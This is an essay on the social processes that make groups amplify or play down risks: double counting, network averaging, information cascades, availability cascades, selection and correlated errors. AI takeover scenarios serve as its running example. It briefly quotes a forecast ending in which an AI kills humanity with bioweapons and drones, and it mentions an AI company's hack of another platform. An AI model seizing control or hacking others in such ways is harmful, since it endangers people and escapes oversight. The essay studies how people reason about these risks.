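# How Communities Amplify Particular Future Scenarios, and What Exchange with Outsiders Can Correct

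## What it means for a group to amplify a scenario

In the study of risk, amplification is a rise in the attention people give a danger, or in the probability they assign to it, caused by social processes rather than new evidence. Attenuation is the opposite, when social processes make a danger seem smaller or keep people from noticing it. The terms come from the social amplification of risk framework, a theory of how people strengthen or weaken messages about a hazard as they pass them along. Communities concerned with AI risk spend much of their time on one family of scenarios (descriptions of how future events might unfold), in which an AI system escapes human control and kills or disempowers everyone. People inside and outside those communities have asked whether this attention has made such scenarios seem more likely than the evidence warrants.

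Suppose twelve people form a reading group on AI risk. They meet every week and usually discuss the same scenario, in which a superintelligent AI behaves well until people trust it and then gets rid of them. In the first week, each member writes down a probability for an AI takeover this century, and the average is 10%. When they repeat the exercise a year later, the average is 18%.

Groups roughly like this do meet. MIT AI Alignment's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) describes an eight-week introductory reading group that meets weekly in small sections and has a unit on threat models, or accounts of how AI could do harm. The story also exists, in "AI 2027", a forecast co-written by the blogger Scott Alexander and published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026) quotes its darker ending, in which the AI covers the prairies and icecaps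 with factories and solar panels, and in mid-2030 releases a dozen biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

There are at least four ways for the group to get from 10% to 18%:

1. The members learned something true. Evidence came in during the year, or they came to understand old evidence better, and it pointed towards takeover.
2. They counted the same arguments repeatedly. Forty conversations felt like forty reasons, when there were perhaps five.
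3. The doubters left, and the people who remained had been worried all along.
4. The scenario became easier to imagine. By now the members can run the story in their heads like a film, and what comes to mind easily tends to feel likely.

All four can be true at once, and they reinforce one another. For example, once the doubters leave, nobody points out that this week's argument is the same as last month's. But only learning gives the group a reason to keep the higher number.

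### Telling the explanations apart

The departure of doubters is the easiest to check. Suppose that in week one, six members put the chance of takeover at 2% and six put it at 18%, for an average of 10%. If the six at 2% stop coming, the average rises to 18%, though no one has changed their mind. So the group should record each person's first answer, compare their later answers only with that one, and ask those who left for their current estimates too. *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the idea to sects that survive a failed prophecy, such as the Jehovah's Witnesses, who expected Armageddon in 1975. The usual explanation is cognitive dissonance, in which people who have given up a lot for a belief can't bear to drop it. The post instead proposes that the moderates leave, so no one remains to restrain the believers who stay.

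Doubters can also leave before they arrive, so to speak, and comparing members with themselves won't catch that. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, quotes a fellow forecaster on the point. Someone whose first reaction to the case for AI risk is that the odds are below one in a million will probably not spend years as the field's resident dissident. They'll go and do something else. The result, Sempere thinks, is a small and clever community with years of work behind its arguments for the risk, and no community that has put the same effort into arguments against. A newcomer can then weigh everything on offer quite honestly and still come out too high. (The same forecaster concedes that this doesn't make the view wrong. Defenders of evolution once had much better prepared arguments than the creationists did, and they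 were right. Sempere's own figure for AI doom is about 10%.)

If the members learned something, they should be able to say what it was and when they learned it. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) names two events that helped push fears of losing control of AI into the national conversation: the OpenAI hack of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, and a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic. If a member's estimate jumps in the week of the hack and stays flat when nothing happens, that looks like learning, especially if people outside the group who saw the same news changed their estimates by about as much. A steady rise through weeks without news looks less like learning. If a member expects in March to be more worried by September, without expecting any particular news, she should already be more worried in March.

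The two events also aren't equally good evidence. The hack is a fact about what AI systems do, while the resignation mostly shows what one well-placed person believes. If that person got the belief from the same essays the group has been reading, the resignation adds little, and treating it as a new reason would be double counting, or mistaking several statements that rest on one source for independent evidence. Members can avoid this by tracing every argument back to its source and counting the sources. quevivasbien, in *A potential problem with group epistemics*, recommends some suspicion of any shared belief where raw evidence is scarce relative to the discussion of it, and deliberately uses artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that can match people at most mental work), as the example. If members lower their estimates when they find that six articles all summarise "AI 2027", they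 had been counting it more than once.

Ease of imagining leaves a different trace. Ask half the members how likely it is that AI will kill everyone by 2035 with engineered pathogens, and ask the other half how likely it is that AI will kill everyone by 2035 by any means at all. The first answer can't properly exceed the second, because every future that contains the detailed story also contains the plain outcome. If the detailed version gets the higher number anyway, the detail has pushed it up. (With six people a side the result would be mostly noise, so a real test needs far more people than a reading group has.)

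A real event shows how hard the sorting is in practice. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard before and after an hour's discussion. Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on the case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and audience questions followed. Soares was helping to measure the effect of his own talk. Of the roughly 180 people who came, 89 answered both surveys. Their mean probability that AI, developed largely unimpeded, would bring extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, six lowered theirs, and 54 did not change theirs.

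The same 89 people answered both surveys, so departing doubters can't explain the rise among them, though another 40 answered only the first survey and might have moved differently. The results don't rule out the other explanations. Among the 15 who had previously heard a little about the arguments, 60% went up and nobody went down, which is what one would expect from either learning something or hearing a vivid talk. The 32 who had already heard "a great deal" also rose, by three percentage points on average, which is harder to explain as learning. Perhaps the conversation held something new for them. If it didn't, they were either counting the same arguments twice or giving the answer that others seemed to want, a possibility that Kestin and Soares raise. Of the ten self-described experts, none went up and two went down, but two people are too few to support a conclusion.

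Selection also affected the answers considerably, since people who give up an evening for a talk with that title are not a representative sample of the public or of experts. Their median answer on arrival, before the talk could influence them, was in the 40–60% range. AI researchers answered nearly the same question in a 2023 survey, without being told to assume that development goes largely unimpeded, and their median was 5%.

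### Attention, probability and importance

"They take the takeover scenario very seriously" could mean three things about the reading group. It could mean that the scenario comes to mind readily and takes up much of the group's time, which is usually called salience. It could mean that members would give the scenario a high probability if asked. Or it could mean that they consider it important, where importance is the probability multiplied by the harm.

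Suppose the group gives takeover a 2% chance and thinks it would kill all 8 billion people alive, for an expected toll of 160 million deaths. Suppose it also gives a 50% chance to a moderate pandemic that would kill a million people, for an expected toll of 500,000. The pandemic is 25 times as likely, but the expected toll of takeover is 320 times as high. If an evening's work does about as much to reduce one danger as the other, which is very uncertain, the group can spend 45 of its 50 evenings on takeover without making a mistake.

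An outsider who sees a group spend 45 evenings out of 50 on takeover can't conclude from this that the probability of takeover is 2%, let alone higher. The expected toll is 160 million at 2%, 80 million at 1%, and 800,000 at 0.01%, which is still more than the pandemic's. A group whose estimate was two hundred times lower would therefore rank the scenarios the same way, and quite possibly keep the same timetable.

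Like the outsider, the members can't infer how likely the scenario is from how much they discuss it. They believed it was 2% likely when they chose to discuss it, and that choice gave them no reason to raise their estimate. They might learn something over the 45 evenings that justifies changing it. But even if they learn nothing, one of them may well come to feel that anything people discuss this much must be fairly likely.

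A post by bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum makes a related point about risks that are hard to analyse. When people first hear of a possible threat to human survival, they might reasonably put its probability at something like 10%, and for most such threats a clearer view would make them less worried. Tested models and a historical record give them that clearer view of climate change, but they mostly can't get one of misaligned AI (AI whose goals differ from the ones its makers wanted), so they stay worried. Staying at 10% is coherent. Suppose a group expects that perfect clarity would take its estimate to 1% nine times out of ten and to 91% one time out of ten. The average is 10%, so that is the right estimate to hold today, even though it will most likely look too high afterwards.

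A group can still misallocate its attention when all its probabilities are right. If ten researchers pool their views, agree on 60% for one scenario and 40% for its rival, and then each choose to work on the likelier one, nobody works on the rival. *Independent impressions*, another post from the effective altruism forums, warns that people who all act on a similar shared belief could "overweight the modal scenario". It suggests, as one remedy, that people let their own impressions guide what they work on.

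The probability is the least reliable part of all these calculations. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* accepts that a 10% chance of extinction over a few decades would make AI a top priority for society, but argues that no one can estimate that chance reliably enough to act on it. This objection applies to the 2% example, because if 2% is a guess that could be off by a factor of a hundred, the 160 million could be too. But it is an objection to the multiplication, and it doesn't support a member who has drifted from 2% to 18%. Many people in this debate also hold estimates far from 2%. Pinker reports that Alexander's published estimates of extinction by AI range from one in five to one in three. At those odds, nobody needs the multiplication to justify paying attention, and the disagreement is about the probability itself.

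### The communities

AI safety researchers try to make advanced AI systems do what people intend and keep them under control. Some work at AI companies, others at universities and nonprofits, and many argue in public on LessWrong and its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues, who described close-knit networks, a shared jargon, heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and some danger of a monoculture. But opinions differ. At a San Francisco picnic that Marketplace covered, one guest agreed that safety is an engineering problem, a second strongly disagreed and wanted a complete stop to advanced AI development, and a third wanted heavy regulation and liability for the companies. Everyone the reporter spoke to shared a sense of urgency.

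Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or effort, often using expected-value calculations like the ones above. The AI safety community partly grew out of effective altruism and still overlaps heavily with it. Effective altruists also work on pandemics, global poverty and animal welfare, so they have to rank AI against other causes, which a group focused only on AI safety never has to do.

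AI ethics researchers focus on the harms AI systems cause now, such as discrimination. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes them and safety researchers as camps that often oppose each other but share some concerns.

Mainstream machine-learning researchers build and study AI systems, and most don't specialise in safety. They are more worried than their reputation suggests. Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. Over half of them saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The safety community's concerns may already have influenced these researchers, as Sempere notes of people in the industry, so they may not be an independent check on that community.

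Superforecasters are generalists with a record of high accuracy on short-term questions, such as those about elections or wars. Most have no career stake in AI. Their record doesn't extend to events decades away, and no one could score a correct forecast of human extinction.

### Attenuation

The processes that raised estimates in the reading group can also lower them, for example in a team of engineers who never discuss takeover. The engineers might all have heard the same reassuring argument many times from the same senior colleague. If none of them can picture how a takeover would happen, it feels remote. Now and then someone who is worried resigns, and the team's average estimate drops by the same arithmetic that raised the reading group's. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, Kestin and Soares similarly suggest that career selection could lower estimates.

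Pandemic risk before 2020 is the clearest large example of a danger that too few people acted on. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* rejects the arguments for existential risk from AI, but says the safety and effective altruism communities were right that society neglects catastrophic risks in general. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that adequate preparation would cost one or two dollars per person per year in most countries. At least 11 high-level panels made recommendations after the 2009 flu pandemic, and governments never carried out most of them. The essay blames mainly voters, who reward spending on relief but not on preparation. If that is right, the danger got far less attention than it deserved even though many experts knew the evidence.

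Each side of the AI debate accuses the other of one of these errors. *Why They Disagree* (2025) catalogues speakers' arguments about AI risk. Six are charges of attenuation, in which speakers claim that researchers and institutions deny or keep quiet about the danger because it is unsettling. Two are charges of amplification, in which speakers claim that fiction and culture have conditioned the public to fear AI. One, that speculative talk obscures the harms AI is already doing, is a charge of both.

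That last combination is easy to fall into because a group has limited time to discuss scenarios. It can raise its estimate of takeover without lowering its estimate of a pandemic, since both could happen. But if it spends 45 of its 50 evenings on takeover, it has only five left for pandemics. Its members may therefore stop thinking about pandemics without deciding that pandemics are unlikely.

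## Models of how belief builds up inside a group

A group can become far more worried than its evidence warrants without anyone in it lying or panicking. Economists and legal scholars have built simple models of how this happens, mostly with fashions, political opinions and toxic waste in mind. Each model leaves out nearly everything about real people to show the effect of one habit, such as copying others.

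### Counting one argument several times

Suppose a member of the reading group gives AI takeover a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. She reads an essay with an argument she hadn't considered, and decides that the facts in it are five times as likely if the scenario is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, she should multiply her odds by five. That gives 5 to 99, or about 5%.

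If she instead hears the argument from four friends who all took it from that essay, she should still end up at about 5%. But if she treats the four conversations as independent evidence, she multiplies the odds by five each time, and her estimate climbs from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56% and finally 86% because she has counted the same argument four times.

Repetition can reassure people just as easily. An engineer who gives the scenario a 50% chance and then hears one equally strong argument against it should lower his estimate to 17%. If he hears that argument from four colleagues and counts it four times, his estimate falls below 0.2%.

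Repetition is much harder to notice when each friend puts the same argument differently or passes on only the conclusion. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion bias, social influence, and uni-dimensional opinions*, call the failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on their connections as well as their accuracy. The model also implies that people's opinions on many separate issues end up along a single left-right spectrum. If this happens in the AI debate, people who expect AGI soon might also tend to expect a takeover and to want a pause in development, even where one belief gives little support to the next. An outsider could mistake that pattern for a coherent theory when it mostly reflects who talks to whom.

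A shared source makes the problem worse. *Social Connectivity, Media Bias, and Correlation Neglect* (Denter, Dumav and Ginzburg, 2019) models voters who all read the same biased newspaper and each learn something privately. They then compare notes on social media as though their information were independent, so they may count the newspaper's report again with every exchange.

### Averaging opinions across a network

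Economists often study this bias with a model that Morris DeGroot published in 1974. Everyone starts with an estimate and, in each round, replaces it with a weighted average of the estimates of the people they listen to. The weights never change. If p(t) is the list of estimates after round t, and T is a table whose rows show each person's weights, then p(t) = T p(t − 1). The estimates eventually converge on a single value, provided that everyone can reach everyone else through some chain of listeners and that the estimates don't keep swapping back and forth.

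*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) gives an example with three people, here called Ana, Ben and Chloe. Ana divides her attention equally between Ben and Chloe, Ben listens only to Ana, and Chloe listens only to Ben. Each person's influence on the final consensus is the sum of their listeners' influence, weighted by the share of attention each listener gives them. Ana and Ben each have an influence of 2/5, and Chloe has 1/5.

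So if Ana starts at 40% and the others at 10%, the three settle on 22%. If Chloe starts at 40% instead, they settle on 16%. The plain average of their starting opinions is 20% in both cases.

Whether a group like this finds the truth depends on how its members divide their attention. Golub and Jackson assume that each person's starting estimate equals the truth plus an independent error that is zero on average. A large group then converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the group grows. The consensus is a weighted average of the starting estimates, so its error is the same weighted average of the starting errors. These errors can't cancel out if one person's error keeps a fixed share of the weight.

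A forum with one famous writer fails this condition. Suppose 1,000 readers each divide their attention equally among the writer and two other readers, who listen to them in return, and the writer divides hers equally among all 1,000. When attention is mutual and evenly divided, a person's influence is their number of links divided by the total of everyone's links. The writer has 1,000 links and the readers have three each, so her influence is 1,000 out of 4,000, or a quarter. It would still be a quarter with a million readers. If her first estimate is 20 percentage points too high and the readers' errors cancel out, the forum settles about five points too high.

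That example assumes the writer listens. If she instead sticks to her first estimate, everyone on the forum eventually adopts it, even though readers still give two thirds of their attention to one another.

Small groups of prominent people also keep a large group from reaching the truth if everyone pays them some attention, directly or through others. Golub and Jackson show that a large group will reach the truth if no small set of members gets far more attention than it gives, and if every small set pays at least some attention to the rest. They also find that the speed of agreement is unrelated to its accuracy, so quick agreement alone is no reason to doubt a group's conclusion.

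This is mostly good news, because people who average naively can get the right answer in many kinds of network. But the model is rigid, as Golub and Jackson acknowledge, since real people can stop listening to someone who keeps getting things wrong. An average also can't exceed the highest number that went into it, so averaging can pull a reading group towards its most worried member, but it can't explain a group in which everyone ends up more worried than anyone was at the start.

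The model also assumes that everyone starts with an opinion, but most people who join a discussion of AI takeover probably don't have much of one. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) lets some people start without one. In its model, the final consensus may reflect only a fraction of what the informed people knew. An informed person's weight depends largely on how many people in the network are nearer to them than to any other informed person. If a newcomer's first contact is a worried friend, the friend's opinion in effect counts for both of them in every later round.

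### Information cascades

People often see what others do without hearing why. Suppose researchers decide, one after another, whether to move into AI safety, which is the right choice if takeover is a serious danger and the wrong one otherwise. Both possibilities are equally likely at the start. Each researcher has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and can see what earlier researchers chose but not their evidence. Anyone who finds the case evenly balanced flips a coin.

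The first researcher follows her own evidence, so she chooses correctly 70% of the time. The second can infer her evidence from her choice. If his own evidence agrees with hers, he makes the same choice, and if it doesn't, he flips a coin. When the first is right, the second is also right with probability 70% + 15% = 85%, so both are right 0.7 × 0.85 = 59.5% of the time. When the first is wrong, the second is also wrong with probability 30% + 35% = 65%, so both are wrong 0.3 × 0.65 = 19.5% of the time. The remaining 21% of the time they disagree, their choices cancel out, and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

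If the first two researchers agree, the third should copy them whatever her own evidence shows, because their agreement favours their choice by about 3 to 1 (59.5 to 19.5), while her evidence could favour the opposite by only 7 to 3. The fourth researcher therefore learns nothing from her choice and should copy too, as should everyone after him. This is called an information cascade. About a quarter of cascades (19.5 out of 79) settle on the wrong answer, so that everyone either enters a field that doesn't matter or stays out of one that does.

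Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch proposed this explanation for local conformity and abrupt changes in mass behaviour in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades* (1992). The economist Abhijit Banerjee published a related model of herding the same year. Copying is each person's best choice in a cascade, but the group ends up only slightly more accurate than one person alone. If one researcher would be right 70% of the time, a thousand in a cascade would be right about 75% of the time. If 101 of them had voted on their private evidence instead, the majority would have been wrong less than once in ten thousand tries.

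Cascades are also fragile. Suppose 200 researchers have moved into AI safety, and someone then publishes evidence against joining that is no more reliable than each researcher's private evidence. The 198 who copied added no information, so the odds in favour of joining were still only about 3 to 1, and the new finding cuts them to about 1.3 to 1. The next researcher whose own evidence also points against joining should now stay out. This reversal will puzzle people who thought the 200 had each judged independently.

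If people report probabilities instead of only their choices, a cascade need not start, because each report reveals that person's evidence. The first researcher has evidence for the danger and says "70%", and the second has evidence against it and says "50%". If seven of the first ten have evidence for the danger and three have evidence against it, the tenth can combine this evidence and arrive at about 97%.

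But reported probabilities are easy to count twice. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with the first's, he will report 84%, which already includes her 70%. A third researcher who treats the two reports as independent counts the first one's evidence twice, the same mistake as in the reading group. The third researcher can avoid this if the others give their reasons along with their numbers, or write down their numbers before hearing anyone else's.

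Members of the AI safety community often publish both probabilities and long arguments, so the strict cascade model probably fits their written debates badly. It fits better where outsiders see only a person's choice, such as changing career, donating or signing an open letter.

### Social pressure and ease of recall

People in a cascade copy others because they want to be right and want to be liked. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) combines these two motives with the availability heuristic, the mental shortcut of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. As more people voice a fear, it becomes easier to recall and seems more plausible, so still more people voice it. Kuran and Sunstein call this loop an availability cascade.

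Kuran and Sunstein's main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State that a local government built around a chemical dump. From 1978, newspapers reported residents' fears that the waste was making them ill. One resident, Lois Gibbs, organised protests and once took a child's coffin and an adult's to the state capitol to keep the story in the news. Officials who thought the danger was small mostly kept quiet, and anyone who questioned the alarming studies risked fierce criticism. The government relocated more than 900 families, and in 1980 Congress passed a law that provided $1.6 billion over five years to clean up toxic waste sites. Later studies discredited the most frightening findings. In 1999, Kuran and Sunstein considered it unproven that the dump had ever posed a significant risk to anyone.

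In these models, one person's insincere agreement can lead another to agree sincerely. Suppose A and B say that the neighbourhood is dangerous. C doubts it, but agrees aloud because he doesn't want to seem stupid or callous. D hears all three, doesn't know that C is pretending, and becomes alarmed herself. She would have felt safe if C had said what he thought.

A group's public agreement can differ sharply from its members' private beliefs. The following example uses the idea of thresholds from the sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Kuran and Sunstein build on. Suppose one member of a group of ten is alarmed about a danger and says so. The other nine privately doubt the danger, but each will voice alarm once enough others have. The most easily swayed needs one person to speak first, the next needs two, and so on up to the last, who needs nine. All ten end up voicing alarm. But if the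 most easily swayed member needs two people instead of one, nobody follows the first speaker and only one person voices alarm, even though everyone's private beliefs are the same as before.

Over time, the doubts themselves may disappear. Kuran and Sunstein describe a Love Canal resident who at first thinks her neighbours are overreacting. As the months pass, she meets fewer people who will admit to doubts and reads fewer sceptical articles, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something everyone else can see. If she gives in, the next doubter has one fewer person to talk to. Hearing one person repeat a claim can have a similar effect, because claims heard often are easy to recall and seem less doubtful.

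The approved opinion depends on the audience. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a graduate student who plays down a toxic spill to her sceptical advisers and exaggerates it to reporters. Someone in an AI safety group may hide doubts about AI takeover for fear of seeming complacent, while an engineer at a software company who worries about it may keep quiet to avoid looking like a crank. Kuran and Sunstein accept that social pressure can conceal a real danger, and that campaigners sometimes do a great deal of good by speaking up. Many campaigners also believe what they say, partly because their friends all believe it too.

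An availability cascade can stay inside a small community whose members talk mostly to each other. In *Precautions against What?*, Sunstein (2005) uses such cascades to help explain why groups, and even nations, fear different things. A local cascade doesn't show that the community is wrong. Kuran and Sunstein point out that its members' private judgements could be closer to the truth than the opinions that dominate outside.

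### Who stays, and which arguments they pass on

A group can look unanimous even if its members don't influence each other. Suppose 100 people read an argument that takeover is likely. It persuades ten of them, who join a forum to discuss it, and the other 90 stay away. A visitor to the forum would find that everyone there who has studied the argument accepts it, even though only ten of the 100 people who read it do.

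The visitor might think that unanimity is at least weak evidence for the argument. Under this kind of selection, it is no evidence at all. If the argument had been much better and had persuaded 60 people, the forum would have been unanimous, and if it had been terrible and had persuaded two, the forum would have been unanimous as well. To learn anything from the members' agreement, the visitor needs to know how many people looked at the argument and walked away. Usually nobody has counted them. (Some of the 90 may have left because they were busy or bored, so they aren't 90 votes against it either.)

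The members also choose which arguments to look for and repeat. Suppose there are ten arguments for the scenario and ten against, all independent and equally strong, so that each one should double or halve a person's odds. Someone who hears all twenty and starts at a probability of 1% should stay there. But the members find and pass on eight of the arguments for the scenario and only two of those against. A newcomer who starts at 1% and hears these ten doubles her odds eight times and halves them twice, which multiplies them by 64 and raises her probability to 39%.

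Every argument she heard was sound, and she heard each one once. Her mistake was assuming that the ten were a fair sample of the twenty. In *A Model of Persuasion*, an earlier version of their work on persuasion bias, DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2000) describe people who act as though those they listen to were a representative sample of everyone with valuable information.

Debate inside a community can make it harder to notice which views are being filtered out. According to Kuran and Sunstein, newspapers at Love Canal printed a range of opinions, but the ones that passed for moderate favoured a massive cleanup, and most of the others differed only over details. A reader could follow the argument for months without meeting anyone who thought the dump was harmless. Likewise, a forum might argue furiously over whether takeover will come in 2030 or 2040 without hearing from anyone who doubts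 that it will come at all.

Some filters also seem sensible. A member might take seriously only people who have shown that they can reason carefully about strange futures. But this rule excludes the early doubters whom Sempere's fellow forecaster described, who left to do something else, so the member can't treat agreement among those who remain as representative of careful thinkers in general. The rule may still be reasonable, since people who have studied a subject usually know more about it.

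### How many opinions a group really holds

Agreement still has value. An estimate that 20 people reach from different evidence has much stronger support than one reached by a single person. How much stronger depends on whether the 20 tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose n people each give an estimate, their errors are about the same size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is r. If r is 0, their errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they all make the same error. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

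n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 20 people and r = 0.5, that is 20 / (1 + 19 × 0.5) = 20 / 10.5, or about 1.9, so the 20 people count as slightly fewer than two independent people.

Each person's error can be treated as the sum of a part that everyone shares, perhaps from an influential essay, and a part of their own. At r = 0.5, the two parts have the same variance. Averaging 20 estimates nearly eliminates the personal parts but doesn't reduce the shared part. If each person is typically off by ten percentage points, the group's average is typically off by about seven. With a million members it would still be off by about seven, because the formula can never give more than 1/r, which here is two.

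Recruiting another 20 people with the same blind spots would therefore raise the total only from 1.90 to 1.95. Adding one outsider instead, whose errors were unrelated to the group's and no larger than a typical member's, would raise it to 2.9, but only if the group gave her about a third of the weight in the combined estimate. If it weighted all 21 people equally, most of the benefit would disappear.

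Estimating r is difficult because r measures how far people's errors are correlated, and their opinions may agree simply because they are all correct. A group could estimate r from questions with known answers, but there is no record of past AI takeovers to score its members against. The value of r matters a lot, because at r = 0.05 the same 20 people would be worth about ten independent ones. Golub and Jackson's encouraging result assumes in effect that r is zero, and no pattern of listening will remove an error that everyone starts with.

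### Where the predictions differ

Several of these processes probably operate together in a real group. But each model predicts something that none of the others predicts on its own, so a group could learn which processes matter by changing one thing at a time.

| Change or test | Model | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Tell members which arguments came from the same source | Double counting | Estimates fall back to what one hearing justifies |
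| Give the best-connected position to someone with a different starting estimate | Averaging across a network | The consensus moves towards that person's estimate, though the arguments are the same |
| Have the same people, with the same evidence, choose in a different order | Information cascade | The group sometimes settles on the opposite answer |
| Collect signed and anonymous answers on the same evening | Reputational cascade | The two sets of answers differ |
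| Stop discussing the scenario for six months | Ease of recall | Estimates drift down, though nobody has learned anything |
| Follow everyone who ever attended, including those who left | Selection of people | The group's average has changed, but individuals' estimates haven't |
| Show newcomers the arguments that members didn't pass on | Selection of arguments | Newcomers' estimates move back towards where they started |
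| Double the membership from the same circle | Correlated errors | The group's average becomes hardly any more accurate |

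## Why communities fix on some risks and not others

Double counting, cascades and one-sided arguments could make a group more worried about almost anything. A reading group could raise its estimate of the risk from asteroid strikes from 10% to 18%, just as it did for AI takeover. Sociologists and anthropologists have tried to explain why a community settles on one danger and dismisses another by looking at how warnings spread, what kind of society the worried people want, and what a shared picture of the future does for those who hold it.

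### How warnings travel

In 1979, an accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania released some radioactivity. The radioactivity probably won't kill anyone, but the accident devastated the company that ran the plant, led to stricter regulation, and reduced the operation of reactors worldwide. Meanwhile, people stayed fairly calm about smoking, driving without seat belts, and radon gas in their homes. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework to explain such mismatches between expert assessments and public concern.

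In this framework, an event produces signals, and "stations" such as scientists, government agencies, newspapers, campaign groups and friends pass them on. Each station notices only some of the signals it receives, interprets them, checks that interpretation with its peers, and sends on an altered version. Information tends to alarm people more if there is a lot of it, if experts dispute it, if it is dramatic, or if it carries a powerful symbol such as a mushroom cloud.

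Experts also influence which risks get attention. In 1984, the US Environmental Protection Agency assessed ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate soil and grain. The agency concentrated on food and groundwater because the public was anxious about contamination there, although it knew that leaded petrol also exposed people to the chemical through the air. As a result, reporters and politicians heard about the contaminated food and water from the start, but not about the airborne exposure.

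People can be alarmed more by what an event seems to foretell than by the damage it does. A train crash that kills many people may cause little wider alarm, because everyone understands trains. But a small accident in a nuclear reactor or a genetics laboratory can cause a great deal, because people take it as a sign that nobody is in control and that worse will follow. The framework therefore predicts that communities will fix on hazards that look new and poorly understood, even if they have hurt few people so far. AI takeover fits this description well. Kasperson and colleagues also list resignations "in conscience" among the events that alarm people most, since they suggest that managers are hiding something. The resignation from Anthropic that Marketplace reported could therefore frighten people far more than its value as evidence justifies.

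The effects can spread well beyond the original hazard. When Switzerland destroyed 200 tons of Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese because of bacteria, rival French producers celebrated at first, but worldwide consumption of the cheese, including the French version, then fell by more than 25%. A frightened response can even increase the danger. After Three Mile Island, operators shut down and restarted reactors more often for safety checks, though shutdown and startup are the riskiest phases of a reactor's operation.

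A message about a risk can also lose force as it passes from one group to the next. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that extinction had the least potential to mobilise them, in every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children had the most. The researchers want the public to demand regulation, so they measured what might move people to act rather than what people believe. They suggest that members of the AI safety community are unusual in being able to hear about their own deaths and stay engaged. If so, the scenario that holds this community's attention also puts many other people off joining it.

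There is some evidence that amplification isn't arbitrary. *Social amplification of risk*, an early analysis, compared the physical consequences, media coverage and public perceptions of 128 hazard events with their social and economic impacts. Social processes substantially shaped those impacts, but the amount of amplification varied systematically with the hazard's characteristics.

The main objection is that nobody can call a response amplified without knowing how large it ought to have been. The sociologist Arie Rip raised this problem in 1988, and *It was like the Titanic*, a James Hutton Institute blog post by a risk researcher, illustrates it with the Zika virus. Someone looking for amplification might count how often the word "Zika" appears on Twitter, but they would then need to say how many mentions are too many, and the framework provides no scale. Kasperson and colleagues deny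 that there is any "true" risk for society to distort, yet they rely on technical experts when they call some risks minor and say that the public underrates others.

Busby and Onggo (2012), in *Managing the social amplification of risk*, suggest that when the science is uncertain or disputed, often the most one can say is that each group believes the other is exaggerating or playing down the danger. Busby and Duckett (2012), in *Social risk amplification as an attribution*, found that people discussing outbreaks of diseases that spread from animals accused one another of "crying wolf" and "scare-mongering". On this view, amplification is a charge that people make against each other, and both sides of the AI debate make similar charges.

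That can't be the full explanation, though, because some of the charges are true. The reading group could check them without knowing the correct level of concern, by comparing how much its own concern rose with how much concern rose among outsiders who saw the same news. This won't show whether the group's first estimate was sensible.

It is also hard to derive testable predictions from the framework. Kasperson, Webler and colleagues (2022), in *The social amplification of risk framework*, agree that it is a framework and not a theory. They describe a study of the American opioid crisis in which the framework helped researchers understand why the public responded so little before 2011, as the warning signs grew. But the researchers couldn't use it to judge whether any given response was appropriate. The framework is more useful for deciding what to investigate than for explaining the findings.

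### Dangers that suit a way of life

The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Risk and Culture* (1982) that people notice the dangers that help them defend the kind of society they want. For example, people who already distrust factory owners find it easier to believe that factories are poisoning the river, because the poisoning would justify restraining the owners.

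Douglas sorted ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how far people depend on one another instead of fending for themselves. "Grid" is how far characteristics such as rank, sex and age determine what a person may do. According to Kahan's *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, the theory predicts that egalitarians with strong group ties should worry about pollution and nuclear power, because they see industry as a source of injustice. Individualists should dismiss those worries because they invite restrictions on business. People who value hierarchy should also dismiss them, because they see them as an attack on the competence of those in charge, but they should worry more about crime and disorder.

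Brenot, Bonnefous and Marris (1998), in *Testing the Cultural Theory of Risk in France*, tested this in face-to-face interviews with 1,022 people. Participants said how endangered they felt by each of 20 risks, then answered 20 questions meant to measure four outlooks (fatalism was the fourth). The results partly matched the theory, since egalitarians were more worried about chemical waste and nuclear power, and people who favoured hierarchy were more worried about terrorism and city crime. But the correlations were very weak. The highest of the 80 was 0.20, on a scale where 1 would be a perfect match, and the four outlooks together explained at most 6.3% of the variation in how people rated any risk. Age, sex, class and similar facts explained only slightly more, at 7.8%.

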